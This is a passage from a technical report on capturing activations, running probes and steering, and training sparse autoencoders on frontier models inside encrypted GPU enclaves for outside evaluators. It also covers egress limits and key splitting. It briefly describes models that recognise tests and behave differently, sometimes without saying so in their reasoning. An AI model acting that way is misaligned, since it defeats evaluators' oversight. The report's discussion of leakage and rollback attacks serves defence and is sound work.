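Slow commands delay prefill much less than decode because each prefill command covers thousands of tokens. If a pass through Kimi K2 takes 2,500 commands at 31 microseconds each, sending them takes 78 milliseconds. That is about 13% of the 0.6 seconds the model needs for an 8,192-token prompt at Goodfire's speed. The GPU can work on earlier commands in the meantime, so the actual delay should be smaller. In decode, the same 78 milliseconds would limit the model to about 13 steps per second.

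Asad and Grunseid's measurements support this. They ran a 120-billion-parameter model on one B200, with CUDA graphs for decode but not for prefill. Confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 8%, depending on the number of requests. When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, the encrypted links between them also slow prefill.

A researcher can also use this to study generated text. The model first generates its answers with CUDA graphs and no hooks. The researcher then feeds the finished text back in and captures the activations during prefill. In the earlier audit example, with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt, the second pass covers 55 million tokens and takes about 65 minutes at 14,000 tokens per second.

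The activations from the two passes may differ slightly because the GPU's rounding depends on how tokens are grouped for processing. This difference rarely matters for a probe unless its score is close to the threshold. The method does not work for steering because steering has to change the activations while the model is generating text.

### Changing the engine's schedule

By default, vLLM uses asynchronous scheduling, preparing the next step while still copying the last step's tokens to the host. Copies cannot overlap in confidential mode, so the extra coordination adds time without any benefit.

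Yin and Wang switched it off with a single setting on a B300. Under protection, Qwen3.6-27B's throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the gap to the 4,522 it reached without protection. Almost all of the remaining gap came from the schedule itself, since an unprotected run with the same setting reached only 4,153. A mixture-of-experts model gained less, rising from 3,981 to 4,296, and still had an overhead of about 5%.

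On an H200 in confidential mode, the setting made almost no difference (3,106 against 3,133 tokens per second), so it probably would not have helped much in the GLM-5.1 test. The gain may differ in eager mode, because Yin and Wang ran these tests with CUDA graphs on.

Larger batches help on both GPU generations because they spread the same commands over more tokens. Splitting the model over fewer GPUs also helps. When Verma and Drean ran one request at a time on B300s, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests at once, it kept 73% and 68%. Researchers should also test speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. On a single Blackwell GPU, it raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%.

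### Computing probe scores on the GPU

For many purposes, the researcher doesn't need the activation itself. The GPU can compute a linear probe's score as soon as the layer finishes, which reduces each 14,336-byte vector from Kimi K2 to two bytes. The scores for 3 billion tokens take 6 GB, compared with 43 TB for the vectors.

vLLM-Lens does not currently work this way. It moves the full vectors to the host, where the researcher's code applies the probe. Computing the score in the hook would remove nearly all of that traffic, although the hook would still need eager mode. The calculation could also become part of a CUDA graph, since it consists only of GPU operations.

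The scores should still leave the GPU in batches. Copying them separately for each of 61 layers, at 40 microseconds per copy, would add 2.4 milliseconds to every decode step. The software can instead collect all the scores in one buffer and copy them once per step, or even once every hundred steps.

Training a probe takes more data than using one, but still very little. If each of 5,000 labelled prompts contributes the vector of its last token, the training set takes 72 MB per layer. Some probes need no stored vectors. For example, the GPU can find the difference between the average activations on true and false statements by keeping only two running sums per layer and two counts. The sums for all 61 layers take 3.5 MB at 32 bits per number.

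Probes based on least squares also need the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of the 7,168 values varies together. The GPU can build it up token by token as

C ← C + xxᵀ,

and subtract the product of the averages at the end. At 32 bits, the matrix takes 206 MB per layer and 12.5 GB for all 61, or 1.6 GB per GPU when eight GPUs share it. Its size does not depend on the number of tokens. The researcher could therefore train a linear probe on billions of tokens without saving any of their activations.

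A researcher who stores only probe scores has to decide what to measure before the run, because trying a new idea later, such as a nonlinear probe, means running the model again. A sensible compromise is to keep scores for every token and full activation vectors for a small random sample.

### Steering during generation

Steering also needs little space. One steering vector for Kimi K2 takes 14 KB, and a set with one vector per layer takes 874 KB. The vector crosses the encrypted path once, before the run starts. The only output is text, at about four bytes per token.

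Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes ordinary evaluations less reliable. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this. It cites the alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of tests that used steering.

Losing CUDA graphs slows steering the most, because steering happens during decode. If the steering vector v and its scale α are constant, the researcher can avoid this slowdown by loading αv as a fixed term of the layer before vLLM records its graph, so that no hook has to run. A layer outputs the sum of its input x, attention output a and feed-forward output m, so adding αv to m has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream after the layer.

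That version steers every token of every request. To steer only some requests, the graph could compute

xᵢ + αᵢv

for each token i and read the strengths αᵢ from a buffer. A strength of zero leaves the token unchanged. The CPU would only have to update the buffer before each step, at the cost of one small copy. More complicated interventions, such as steering only after the model has written a certain word, could use the same buffer.

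### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher gives it activations and a question, such as "What is the model planning to do?", and it answers in ordinary text. It can reveal things that no existing probe detects, but its answers may be wrong or made up, so the researcher has to check them by other means.

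The activations take up little space. Fifty vectors from Kimi K2 take up 717 KB, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to send at 10 GB/s. Fifty vectors from each of 5,000 prompts take up 3.6 GB.

Memory for the oracle is a bigger problem. A complete second copy of a 744-billion-parameter model does not fit on the same eight H200s as the original. An oracle can instead share the original model's weights and add only a small set of trained weights, called a LoRA adapter. The activations then never have to leave the GPUs, but the original model and the oracle have to share computing time.

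Training the adapter is slower inside the enclave. Verma and Drean measured a 32% loss of throughput when they trained an adapter for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on eight H200s, and a 30% loss for Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Adapter training loses more throughput than full training because the GPU does less work per command. An evaluator could avoid this loss by using an oracle the developer has already trained, but would then have to trust the developer's training.

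### Reading features from an SAE that already exists

Running a trained SAE takes more memory than running a probe but much less than training an SAE. Reading features requires only the encoder, which computes them from an activation. For an SAE with 262,144 features on Kimi K2, the encoder takes 3.8 GB, half the size of the whole SAE. Each of the eight GPUs can hold the encoder weights for an eighth of the features and apply them to its own copy of the residual stream.

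The encoder needs about 3.8 billion arithmetic operations per token. At 14,000 tokens per second, this is about 3% of the computing speed Yin and Wang measured on one B300. Running the encoder on a single layer therefore adds little work compared with running the model.

The encoders for all 61 layers just fit on the H200 server from the earlier memory budget, taking 229 GB of the 249 GB left for SAEs and captured activations. But running them all at once would need the full computing power of about two B300s at that speed, so the model would slow down noticeably. Reading ten or fifteen layers at a time would be easier.

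In some SAEs, each feature becomes active when its own score passes a fixed threshold. If the researcher wants only ten known features from such an SAE, the GPU can compute them with ten vectors and ignore the rest, which takes as much memory and compute as ten probes. Other SAEs keep only the strongest features for each token, so the GPU has to compute all 262,144 scores to find out whether any of the ten is among them.

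The next table compares these methods for one layer of Kimi K2 over the 55 million tokens in the audit with reasoning. Each score or feature strength takes two bytes.

| Method | Loaded onto the GPUs | Data per token | Total for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the full residual stream | Nothing | 14,336 bytes | 788 GB |
| One linear probe | 14 KB | 2 bytes | 110 MB |
| 100 linear probes | 1.4 MB | 200 bytes | 11 GB |
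| Steering | 14 KB | 4 bytes of text | 220 MB |
| SAE with 64 active features | 3.8 GB | 384 bytes | 21 GB |
| Ten chosen SAE features | 143 KB | 20 bytes | 1.1 GB |
| Activation oracle, 50 vectors per prompt | Adapter or second model | Depends on the tokens chosen | 3.6 GB, if the vectors leave the GPU |

### How much a set of scores can reveal

Small outputs are easier to check before they leave the enclave, but they can still leak information. If a researcher applies many probes to the same activation x, the scores form a vector s = Px, where each row of P is one probe. With 7,168 independent probes, anyone who knows P can recover the activation as x = P⁻¹s, apart from rounding errors. Fewer scores may be enough to identify the prompt.

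Egress rules therefore have to limit the number of scores per token as well as total bytes. Releasing only averages over many prompts, or the share of prompts on which a probe fires, reveals far less. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical signals without revealing the weights, followed by checks that limit how much anyone can extract. Pour Demain's test on Tinfoil's platform also demonstrated such an access-control layer.

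Probe and steering vectors need the same care when they leave the enclave. A vector the evaluator trained there reveals the model's width and a direction in its activations that a rival might find useful. If the evaluator needs only the test results, the vector can stay inside.

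## Storing activations on encrypted disks and sending them to other machines

Probe scores for 3 billion tokens fit in 6 GB, but training an SAE or testing an idea that came up after the run requires keeping the activation vectors themselves. These soon outgrow the confidential VM's memory. The VM then has to encrypt them and either write them to the host's disk or send them over a network the host controls.

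### From protected memory to the drive

Suppose the capture software has collected one layer's activations for 65,536 tokens of Kimi K2, which come to 940 MB. The CPU has already decrypted the GPU's copy, so the block sits unencrypted in the VM's private memory. It then takes this route:

1. The capture software compresses the block and passes it to the VM's operating system as a file.
2. A disk-encryption layer, on Linux usually dm-crypt, encrypts the file in sectors of 512 or 4,096 bytes. The key stays in protected memory.
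3. The operating system copies the encrypted sectors to a bounce buffer in shared memory, because a virtual disk cannot read the VM's private memory.
4. The host reads the buffer and writes the sectors to the drive.

The operating system's bounce buffer for disk and network traffic is separate from the one the GPU uses. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid traced the operating system's buffer and saw only disk and network traffic in it. Saving activations therefore does not take buffer space from copies between GPU and host, but every byte passes through two sets of buffers and is encrypted twice.

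Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured the speed of an encrypted disk, so it has to be estimated. At 14,000 tokens per second and Goodfire's 11,000 compressed bytes per token, one layer produces 0.15 GB/s and all 61 produce 9.4 GB/s. A single core in Asad and Grunseid's server could encrypt 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. Disk encryption normally uses a different AES mode, XTS. If XTS is about as fast, encrypting one layer takes about 1% of a core and encrypting all 61 takes about two-thirds of one. Yin and Wang's B300 server has 172 cores, so encryption is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The extra copy, the host's virtual-disk software or the drive itself could be. A researcher can test this by writing a file larger than the VM's memory, because the operating system may hold a smaller file in memory and make the disk look faster than it is.

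On an ordinary server, NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage lets a drive exchange data with GPU memory without going through host memory. Yin and Wang leave GPUDirect for future work, so their tests do not show whether it works in confidential mode. It is unlikely to work on current systems because the firewall around protected GPU memory blocks drives as well as network cards. The GPU would also have to encrypt the data with the disk key before sending it. Until a provider demonstrates that this works, researchers should plan to move the data through the VM.

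### Altered and outdated data

Encryption stops the host from reading the data on the disk but not from changing it. If the host alters one 16-byte block of an XTS-encrypted sector, the VM decrypts that block to random bits without detecting the change. In an uncompressed file, this would replace eight values of an activation vector with noise.

Linux can detect such changes with a further layer, dm-integrity, which stores an authentication tag for each sector. A 16-byte tag and a 12-byte nonce (a number that the cipher uses only once) add 28 bytes to each 4,096-byte sector. This is 0.7% more storage, or about 0.2 TB for a 33 TB dataset. To protect data from a crash halfway through a write, dm-integrity normally writes everything to a journal first and then to its final place, which roughly halves the writing speed.

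Tags still don't prevent rollback, in which the host returns an old sector with its old tag, which remains valid. Suppose a developer retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, and the evaluator stores the new version's activations on the same disk as the old version's. The host could return the old activations so that the evaluator sees no change.

Activations are easier to protect against rollback than a database, because the software writes them once and never edits them. The capture program can encrypt each file with AES-GCM and keep a list of the tags and nonces in protected memory. An old file would not match the list. For 33 TB in files of 1 GB, the list takes less than 1 MB, and the program needs no journal. However, the VM has to read a whole file before it can check the tag. If the program encrypts the data in 1 MB pieces instead, the VM can check small reads, but the list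 grows to about 0.9 GB.

The list also has to survive a restart, and if the VM saves it to the same disk, the host can roll back the list as well. The VM can prevent this by sending a 32-byte hash of the latest list to a machine outside the host's control, such as one belonging to the evaluator.

All these measures assume that the VM's memory is secure. ANSSI considers confidential computing a good complement to disk encryption, but not secure enough against an administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. An administrator who broke into the VM's memory would get both the disk keys and the list of tags.

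### What fits on a local disk

Yin and Wang's B300 server has one 7.6 TB drive and two 960 GB drives, or about 9.5 TB of disk. If the small drives hold the operating system and the large one holds a 744 GB model, about 6.9 TB remains on the large drive for activations.

The drive could hold compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for 620 million tokens, about a fifth of the set that Goodfire collected. It would fill in about 12 hours, or in 12 minutes if the researcher captured all 61 layers.

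An audit needs much less storage. The 4.4 TB from all 61 layers in the earlier audit of 5,000 prompts would fit. Including the model's reasoning raises the total to 48 TB, but the researcher could still keep eight of the 61 layers.

The limit is specific to this server. Five 7.6 TB drives would hold Goodfire's 33 TB, and an operator could install them if the server has room. The 2.6 PB from all layers would take about 345 such drives, so a dataset that large still needs remote storage.

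### Object storage

Cloud companies sell object storage, which keeps whole files under unique names and delivers them over a network. Most of these services support the interface of Amazon's S3. Tilde Research's *Activault* is an open-source tool that collects activations and uploads them to such a service. According to Tilde Research, this cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight. The tool's documentation doesn't break the saving down, but it describes local disk storage as very expensive and S3 as cheap, so most of the saving probably comes from that difference.

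Activault combines several batches into one large file and uploads it while the model continues with the next texts. A sample file from Llama 3.3 70B holds 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, with 8,192 values per token. At 16 bits per value, that comes to 1.07 GB. The tool stores the token IDs in the same file so researchers can look up which text activated a feature. During SAE training, it downloads the next files while the GPU works on the current one, and by default it keeps only two files in memory.

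Upload speed limited Activault more than model speed did. Tilde Research tried faster serving engines, but the whole job took about as long as before because uploads couldn't keep up with the model. In an enclave with a similarly slow connection, the delays that confidential mode adds to the model would matter little, because uploads would still be the bottleneck. Sending compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 requires about 1.2 Gbit/s per node, while sending them from all 61 layers requires 75 Gbit/s.

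Activault's documentation mentions no encryption, so an enclave would need a modified version. Storage companies offer to encrypt files, but they may then also hold the keys, so the VM has to encrypt each file before uploading it. Activault also names its folders after the layers and saves separate files with the model's configuration, the shape of the data, and the mean and spread of the activations. For a closed model, these names and files would reveal some of the details that the developer keeps secret, so the enclave should encrypt these files too and use random names.

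File sizes, like the sizes of GPU copies, can also reveal the model's width. Padding all files to a fixed size that has no simple relation to the number of tokens would prevent this.

Storage prices depend on the provider and on how often the researcher reads the data. The table assumes a 100 Gbit/s network connection running at full speed and a storage price of $20 per TB per month, which is a round number for planning.

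| Kimi K2 activations for 3 billion tokens | Size | Storage per month | Time to upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, compressed | 33 TB | $660 | 44 minutes |
| 61 layers, compressed at the same rate | 2.0 PB | $40,000 | 45 hours |
| 61 layers, uncompressed | 2.6 PB | $52,000 | 58 hours |

Some providers charge less to store data that nobody is using. CoreWeave's *Slash Storage Costs up to 75% With Automated Usage-Based Billing Levels* advertises savings of up to 75% from billing levels that depend on usage. This would help more with a dataset that sits idle between studies than with one on which an SAE is training.

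Many providers also charge for moving data out of their network, so Tilde Research advises users to keep the GPUs and storage in the same region or data centre. At an assumed fee of $50 per TB, one pass through the 33 TB set would cost $1,650, the same as two and a half months of storage.

### Who holds the keys

Trask and colleagues explain that the processor creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. If the disk key exists only in the enclave's memory, it is lost too, and nobody can read the disk again. This is convenient for temporary files, but a study that lasts several weeks needs a disk key that survives a restart, so somebody outside the enclave has to keep it.

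A key broker can check a confidential VM before giving it the disk's encryption key. Phoeniqs' *Confidential Computing for Privacy-Preserving AI* describes one such service. The VM sends its attestation report to the broker, which checks it and issues short-lived credentials. The VM uses these to open a mutually authenticated connection, over which it receives the key. Phoeniqs runs its broker in a protected environment on an IBM mainframe and says that large cloud companies typically run theirs in ordinary VMs under their own control. Phoeniqs is promoting its own product, but where the broker runs matters because anyone who controls both the broker and the disk can read everything on the disk.

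Neither the developer nor the evaluator should hold the whole key. A developer with the key could decrypt the activations and reconstruct the test prompts, and an evaluator who obtained a copy of the files could use them to attack the weights. They can avoid this by splitting the key K into two random-looking shares,

K = K_D ⊕ K_E,

where ⊕ combines the shares bit by bit and one share alone reveals nothing about K. The developer keeps K_D, the evaluator keeps K_E, and each sends its share only to an enclave whose attestation report it has checked.

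Splitting the key also lets either party delete the data. Once the enclave has stopped and one party has destroyed its share of the key, nobody can read the files or any copies the host has made. Overwriting 33 TB would take hours and would leave those copies intact. Deletion only works if no backup of the destroyed share exists, which the other party has to take on trust.

Either party can also end the study early by withholding its share. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special privilege. Evaluators should therefore agree with the developer in advance how long both sides will keep their shares available.

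Updating the software changes its hash, so a broker that accepts only the old hash will not release the key. Research code changes often, and approving a whole new system for every correction would be slow. It is more practical to attest a base system that rarely changes and have it run only research scripts that both parties have approved.

The same arrangement lets a researcher move activations to another machine. A second enclave, perhaps one with cheaper GPUs for training SAEs, presents its own attestation report, receives both shares and downloads the encrypted files. The host and the storage company handle only ciphertext. If the data goes directly from one enclave to the other, each must verify that it is connected to the right machine. Trask and colleagues have the enclave create a temporary key pair at startup and include the public key in its attestation report, which ties the encrypted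 connection to the software described in the report. Because confidential mode blocks direct network access to GPU memory, the data must still pass through the CPUs at both ends.

### What may leave the enclave

Encrypted activations can move freely between approved enclaves, but decrypted ones cannot go to the evaluator's own computer, because they reveal both the prompts and information about the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a set-up in which a server computes on encrypted data and the client sees the activations at every nonlinear step. The paper acknowledges that this does not protect the model. The activations divide the network into shallow segments, and the client can fit each one separately with regression that takes little compute, instead of having to work out the whole network at once.

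The paper describes this as a limitation and does not report an attack, and its genomic model differs from a large language model. The argument still suggests that activations from all layers are more dangerous than their volume alone implies. A rival with activations from every layer of Kimi K2 can imitate the layers one at a time, whereas a rival with activations from only one layer in the middle has to imitate some 30 layers together.

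Developers and evaluators have tried several ways of controlling what data leaves the enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in the 2024 trial with GPT-2, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute could each approve or deny every computation. Such approvals are manageable for an evaluation that runs in under two hours, but not for a study with thousands of small experiments. The system in *Attestable Audits* sends benchmark results to a public registry, where users can check that they are talking to a model that passed. This suits a final score, but the evaluator's working results would usually be too sensitive to publish. Pour Demain's design, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, lets evaluators capture activations, steer the model, study which experts the router selects and compute gradients with respect to the input.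 Separate controls restrict and monitor what they export.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes an architecture with a similar division. Evaluators work through the standard interface mentioned earlier, and an egress pipeline limits how much anyone could extract from the results. The paper proposes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

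The abstract of that proposal gives no figure for the limit, but a cap on the number of bytes illustrates how one would work. A results file of n bits can carry at most n bits of stolen weights, however cleverly someone hides them. The table compares several kinds of results with the 744 GB of weights in the earlier example.

| Result | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accuracies, rounded to whole percentages | 0.8 KB | About a billionth |
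| One linear probe | 14 KB | 0.000002% |
| References to the 20 strongest examples for each of 262,144 SAE features | 21 MB | 0.003% |
| One probe's scores for 55 million tokens | 110 MB | 0.015% |
| One SAE with 262,144 features | 7.5 GB | 1% |
| 64 SAE features per token, 3 billion tokens | 1.2 TB | 1.5 times as large |
| One layer of activations, 3 billion tokens, compressed | 33 TB | 44 times as large |
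| 61 layers of activations, 3 billion tokens | 2.6 PB | 3,500 times as large |

A cap of 1 GB over the whole study would allow the first four results and keep any theft of weights below about 0.13%. The last three results are each larger than the model, so a cap that allowed any of them would offer no meaningful protection. Terabyte-scale data must therefore stay inside, whatever the exact figure in the ICML design.

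A byte limit alone cannot prevent leaks, because secrets can be small. The model's width and number of layers fit in a few bytes. The token IDs of 5,000 prompts with 1,000 tokens each take only 20 MB, so a file the size of the probe scores could hold the evaluator's entire test set five times. Anything sent to the developer needs its own, much lower limit.

Averages can also reveal individual prompts. If an evaluator exports the average activation μₙ over n prompts and then the average μₙ₋₁ without the last one, anyone can calculate the missing activation:

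xₙ = nμₙ − (n − 1)μₙ₋₁.

Each release looks harmless by itself, so the pipeline has to compare new requests with earlier ones. Rounding also helps, because the formula multiplies rounding errors. If each average over about 5,000 prompts is off by up to 0.01, the result can be off by up to about 100. The values in Tilde Research's sample file from Llama 3.3 70B lie between −7 and 4, so errors of that size would hide them.

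### Security against scrutiny

RUSI describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need. Its report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The seven kinds of risk it identifies include theft of a model and reconstruction of its capabilities. Bulk activations could contribute to both, so developers have good reason to keep them inside the enclave. That reason doesn't justify withholding a probe's accuracy or a short list of SAE features.

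Even under a well-designed limit, evaluators can't look through the raw data on their own machines, share it with other experts, or check years later whether an old result still holds. They also can't always say in advance what they will need. For example, Apollo Research wants to detect models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning, and a researcher with that goal may need several attempts to find the right signal.

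Encrypted storage can partly make up for this. If the activations stay on disk for a few months, the evaluator can run new analyses inside the enclave and export only the results. A strict limit on exports is much easier to accept if the activations remain available. Storing a single-layer set of 33 TB for six months would cost about $4,000 at the price assumed above, which is small compared with the cost of the GPUs that produced the data.

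*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a similar view of secure evaluation infrastructure in general. It expects such infrastructure to allow more meaningful outside scrutiny with limited trade-offs in security, but points to a gap between the systems that are possible and those that exist. The ICML proposal suggests a pilot facility to help close this gap. In the programme for a November 2026 event, OpenMined proposed a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance partner and a frontier AI company, in which only "bounded, signed results" would leave the enclave. Such a pilot could also measure how fast an enclave can write activations to encrypted storage and read them back, which existing benchmarks omit.

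## Training sparse autoencoders inside the enclave

Training an SAE is the main reason to keep terabytes of activations on encrypted disks. It also takes a lot of GPU memory, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight. No paper found so far describes training an SAE inside an enclave, so estimates have to combine SAE experiments on ordinary GPUs with speed tests of confidential hardware.

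### Equations and training loop

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into feature strengths z, and its decoder turns z into an approximation x̂ of the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where the SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

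An older design keeps every positive value and adds a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, on the total strength of the features. This penalty also weakens features that ought to be strong. Researchers have to adjust λ by trial and error to get the sparsity they want, whereas with TopK they set it directly by choosing k.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Load a batch of activations, often 4,096 vectors, and scale them.
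2. Run the encoder and decoder and measure the error.
3. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to each weight.
4. Update the weights with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient.

One pass through 3 billion activation vectors takes about 732,000 training steps at 4,096 vectors per batch. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 vectors per batch so that more GPUs could work in parallel. The same pass would take about 23,000 steps at that batch size.

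Some features stop responding to any input during training, but these dead features still take up memory. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died if they did nothing to prevent it, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features remained alive. In their own 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, only 7% died. To keep features alive, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead features to predict the remaining error. The additional training term increased computation by about 10%, which is worthwhile on a GPU with little spare memory.

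### Memory for weights and optimizer

An SAE with 1,048,576 features for Kimi K2 has 2 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 ≈ 15 billion weights, which take 30 GB at 16 bits. Adam's two moving averages, stored at 32 bits, take another 120 GB in total, and the gradients take 30 GB at 16 bits.

| Memory for training at width 7,168 | 262,144 features | 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 7.5 GB | 30 GB |
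| Gradients, 16-bit | 7.5 GB | 30 GB |
| Adam's averages, 32-bit | 30 GB | 120 GB |
| Total with 32-bit averages | 45 GB | 180 GB |
| Total with 16-bit averages | 30 GB | 120 GB |
| Total with 8-bit averages | 23 GB | 90 GB |

Training also needs working space. Each vector in a batch produces one value for each of the million features, so a batch of 4,096 vectors takes up 8.6 GB at 16 bits before TopK discards most of the values. A batch of 131,072 would take up 275 GB, so the software has to process it in parts. With 32-bit averages, the larger SAE needs a B300, because the 180 GB in the table leaves no working space on a B200.

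A 16-million-feature SAE, the size Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4, would have about 240 billion weights at Kimi K2's width. Training it with 32-bit averages would take 2.9 TB of memory, more than the 2.3 TB in eight B300s.

### Training at lower precision

Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* provides the most detailed evidence on saving memory. It is undated, names no author apart from the account "chanind-goodfire", and shows no sign of peer review. However, it lists its settings in detail and reports failures as well as savings.

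The study trained SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, using eleven combinations of number formats. The main comparison used 32,768 features and 500 million tokens. Neither storing the weights at 16 bits nor multiplying matrices at 8 bits made a meaningful difference to quality. Storing Adam's moving averages as 8-bit integers had no detectable effect on the mean score across 113 probing tasks.

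The study left the first tokens of each text, which produce unusually large activations, out of training. When tested on these tokens, the Gemma SAE trained with 8-bit averages had 23 times the error of the full-precision SAE. With 16-bit averages, the error was 1.22 times that of the full-precision SAE, although this figure comes from a single run.

Stochastic rounding reduced the 8-bit error from 23 times to 2.1 times. Ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent 8-bit values, so a long series of small updates may have no effect. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each value is, so small updates add up. It used no extra memory and lengthened each training step by about 1.6%.

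Another problem with 8-bit averages appeared in SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each feature. They ended up with 70 active features per token, compared with 17 at full precision, and the increase was not visible in the training error. In one short run, keeping full-precision averages for only the thresholds largely fixed this.

An evaluator may care most about rare and unusual inputs, so 16-bit averages are the safer choice if they fit in memory. If only 8-bit averages fit, stochastic rounding is essential.

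With 8-bit averages, Goodfire fitted a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B into 49 GB on one H100. Recomputing some intermediate values instead of storing them saved memory but lengthened steps by 31% to 39% in tests with fewer features. Goodfire ran the million-feature SAE for only 200 steps and measured quality only up to 524,288 features. At Kimi K2's width, the same SAE would have 3.1 times as many weights and need 110 to 152 GB, depending on how much the working space grows, so it could fit on one B200 and might fit on one H200.

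In the study, a training step with 4,096 vectors on an H100 took 0.13 seconds for 262,144 features and 0.81 seconds for a million. If the time grows in proportion to vector width, one H100 could train on roughly 10,400 Kimi K2 vectors per second with the smaller SAE and 1,600 with the larger. A pass through 3 billion vectors would then take about 3.3 days with the smaller SAE and three weeks with the larger.

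### Why activations have to be shuffled

Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a context, so their activations resemble each other. A batch from one document would push the SAE's weights towards that document's subject, and the next batch would push them towards another. Anthropic shuffles activations so that its SAEs don't learn false patterns from the order of the data.

When Anthropic began training SAEs, its data fitted on one GPU and was easy to shuffle. When the data outgrew memory, the company split the shuffling into K jobs, each of which read the whole dataset but wrote only its share of the shuffled output. Shuffling took hours at first and later days, and it had become "a major headache" by the time the dataset reached 100 TB.

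Anthropic then switched to a method in which each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, for example, 100 files. The first file from every job belongs to the first hundredth of the final order, the second file to the second hundredth, and so on. The jobs can then shuffle each hundredth separately, and repeat the process on any hundredth that is still too large for memory. With 100 GB of memory per job, one round can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB.

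Goodfire's 33 TB of Kimi K2 activations would need three rounds at those settings. A server with 3 TB of host memory needs only two, because a hundredth of the uncompressed data is 430 GB, which fits in memory. Each round through the disk reads and writes the full 33 TB, which takes nearly two hours at a combined read and write speed of 10 GB/s.

The capture software could avoid the first round by writing each vector, as it arrives, to one of 100 files chosen at random. The training program would then load one file at a time, shuffle it in memory and send it to the GPU.

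Picking random vectors directly from the encrypted disk would be slower. If the capture program encrypted the data in 1 MB pieces, the VM would read about 70 times as much data as it needed.

### Storing all activations or training beside the model

At Goodfire's speed, one eight-GPU node needs about 60 hours to store one layer's activations for all 3 billion tokens. Sending the 33 TB back to a single GPU takes about 55 minutes per pass if the GPU decompresses the data, or the 72 minutes calculated earlier if the CPU does.

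Even 72 minutes is 1.5% of the 3.3 days that one H100 would need to train the smaller SAE, so the encrypted path hardly slows training. The path matters more for very small SAEs. With 16,384 features, the GPU could process vectors about 16 times as fast and would use nearly a quarter of the path's capacity.

Once the activations are on disk, the enclave can delete the model's weights and use all its GPUs for SAE training. The developer has to trust the enclave with the weights for a much shorter time, and researchers can train more SAEs without running the model again.

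Keeping activations in a rolling GPU memory buffer that is refilled from new text, as He and colleagues did, avoids storing them on disk. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also trained their SAEs from such a buffer and used each selected activation once.

The earlier budget for eight H200s left 249 GB for SAEs and activations. Training the smaller SAE with 32-bit averages takes 45 GB plus a few gigabytes of working space, so the buffer could hold about 14 million vectors, enough to mix 14,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. The million-feature SAE would leave room for only about 3 million vectors. In both cases the activations stay on the GPUs, so they never pass through the encrypted path to the host.

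The model and the SAE must then share computing time. If eight GPUs split the SAE's work perfectly at H100 speeds, training on 3 billion tokens would take about 70 hours for the smaller SAE and five days for the larger. Each later SAE would require another 60 hours of running the model.

The simplest arrangement has no buffer. The SAE trains on each batch as soon as the model produces it, so only texts within the same batch get mixed. A batch of 4,096 vectors can hold just four texts of 1,024 tokens. Larger batches and shorter texts allow more mixing. Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens, so their batches could hold 2,048 different texts, but contexts that short would not cover the long reasoning that many evaluations study.

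### Replaying a smaller set

A researcher who stores activations can use the same ones more than once to train an SAE. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, a paper listed by ICML, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how often an SAE can reuse activations.

Their main experiment used the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 128,000 features on a total of 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion vectors. Within each total, they varied how many vectors were distinct, from all of them to a small set that the SAE went through 128 times. They scored each of the 96 SAEs by explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE reproduces.

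Quality rose quickly as the set of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. The next table gives the smallest set tested that came within 0.005 of the best score, for a total of 1.28 billion vectors.

| Features | Distinct activations needed | Passes over the set | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.703 |
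| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 0.720 |

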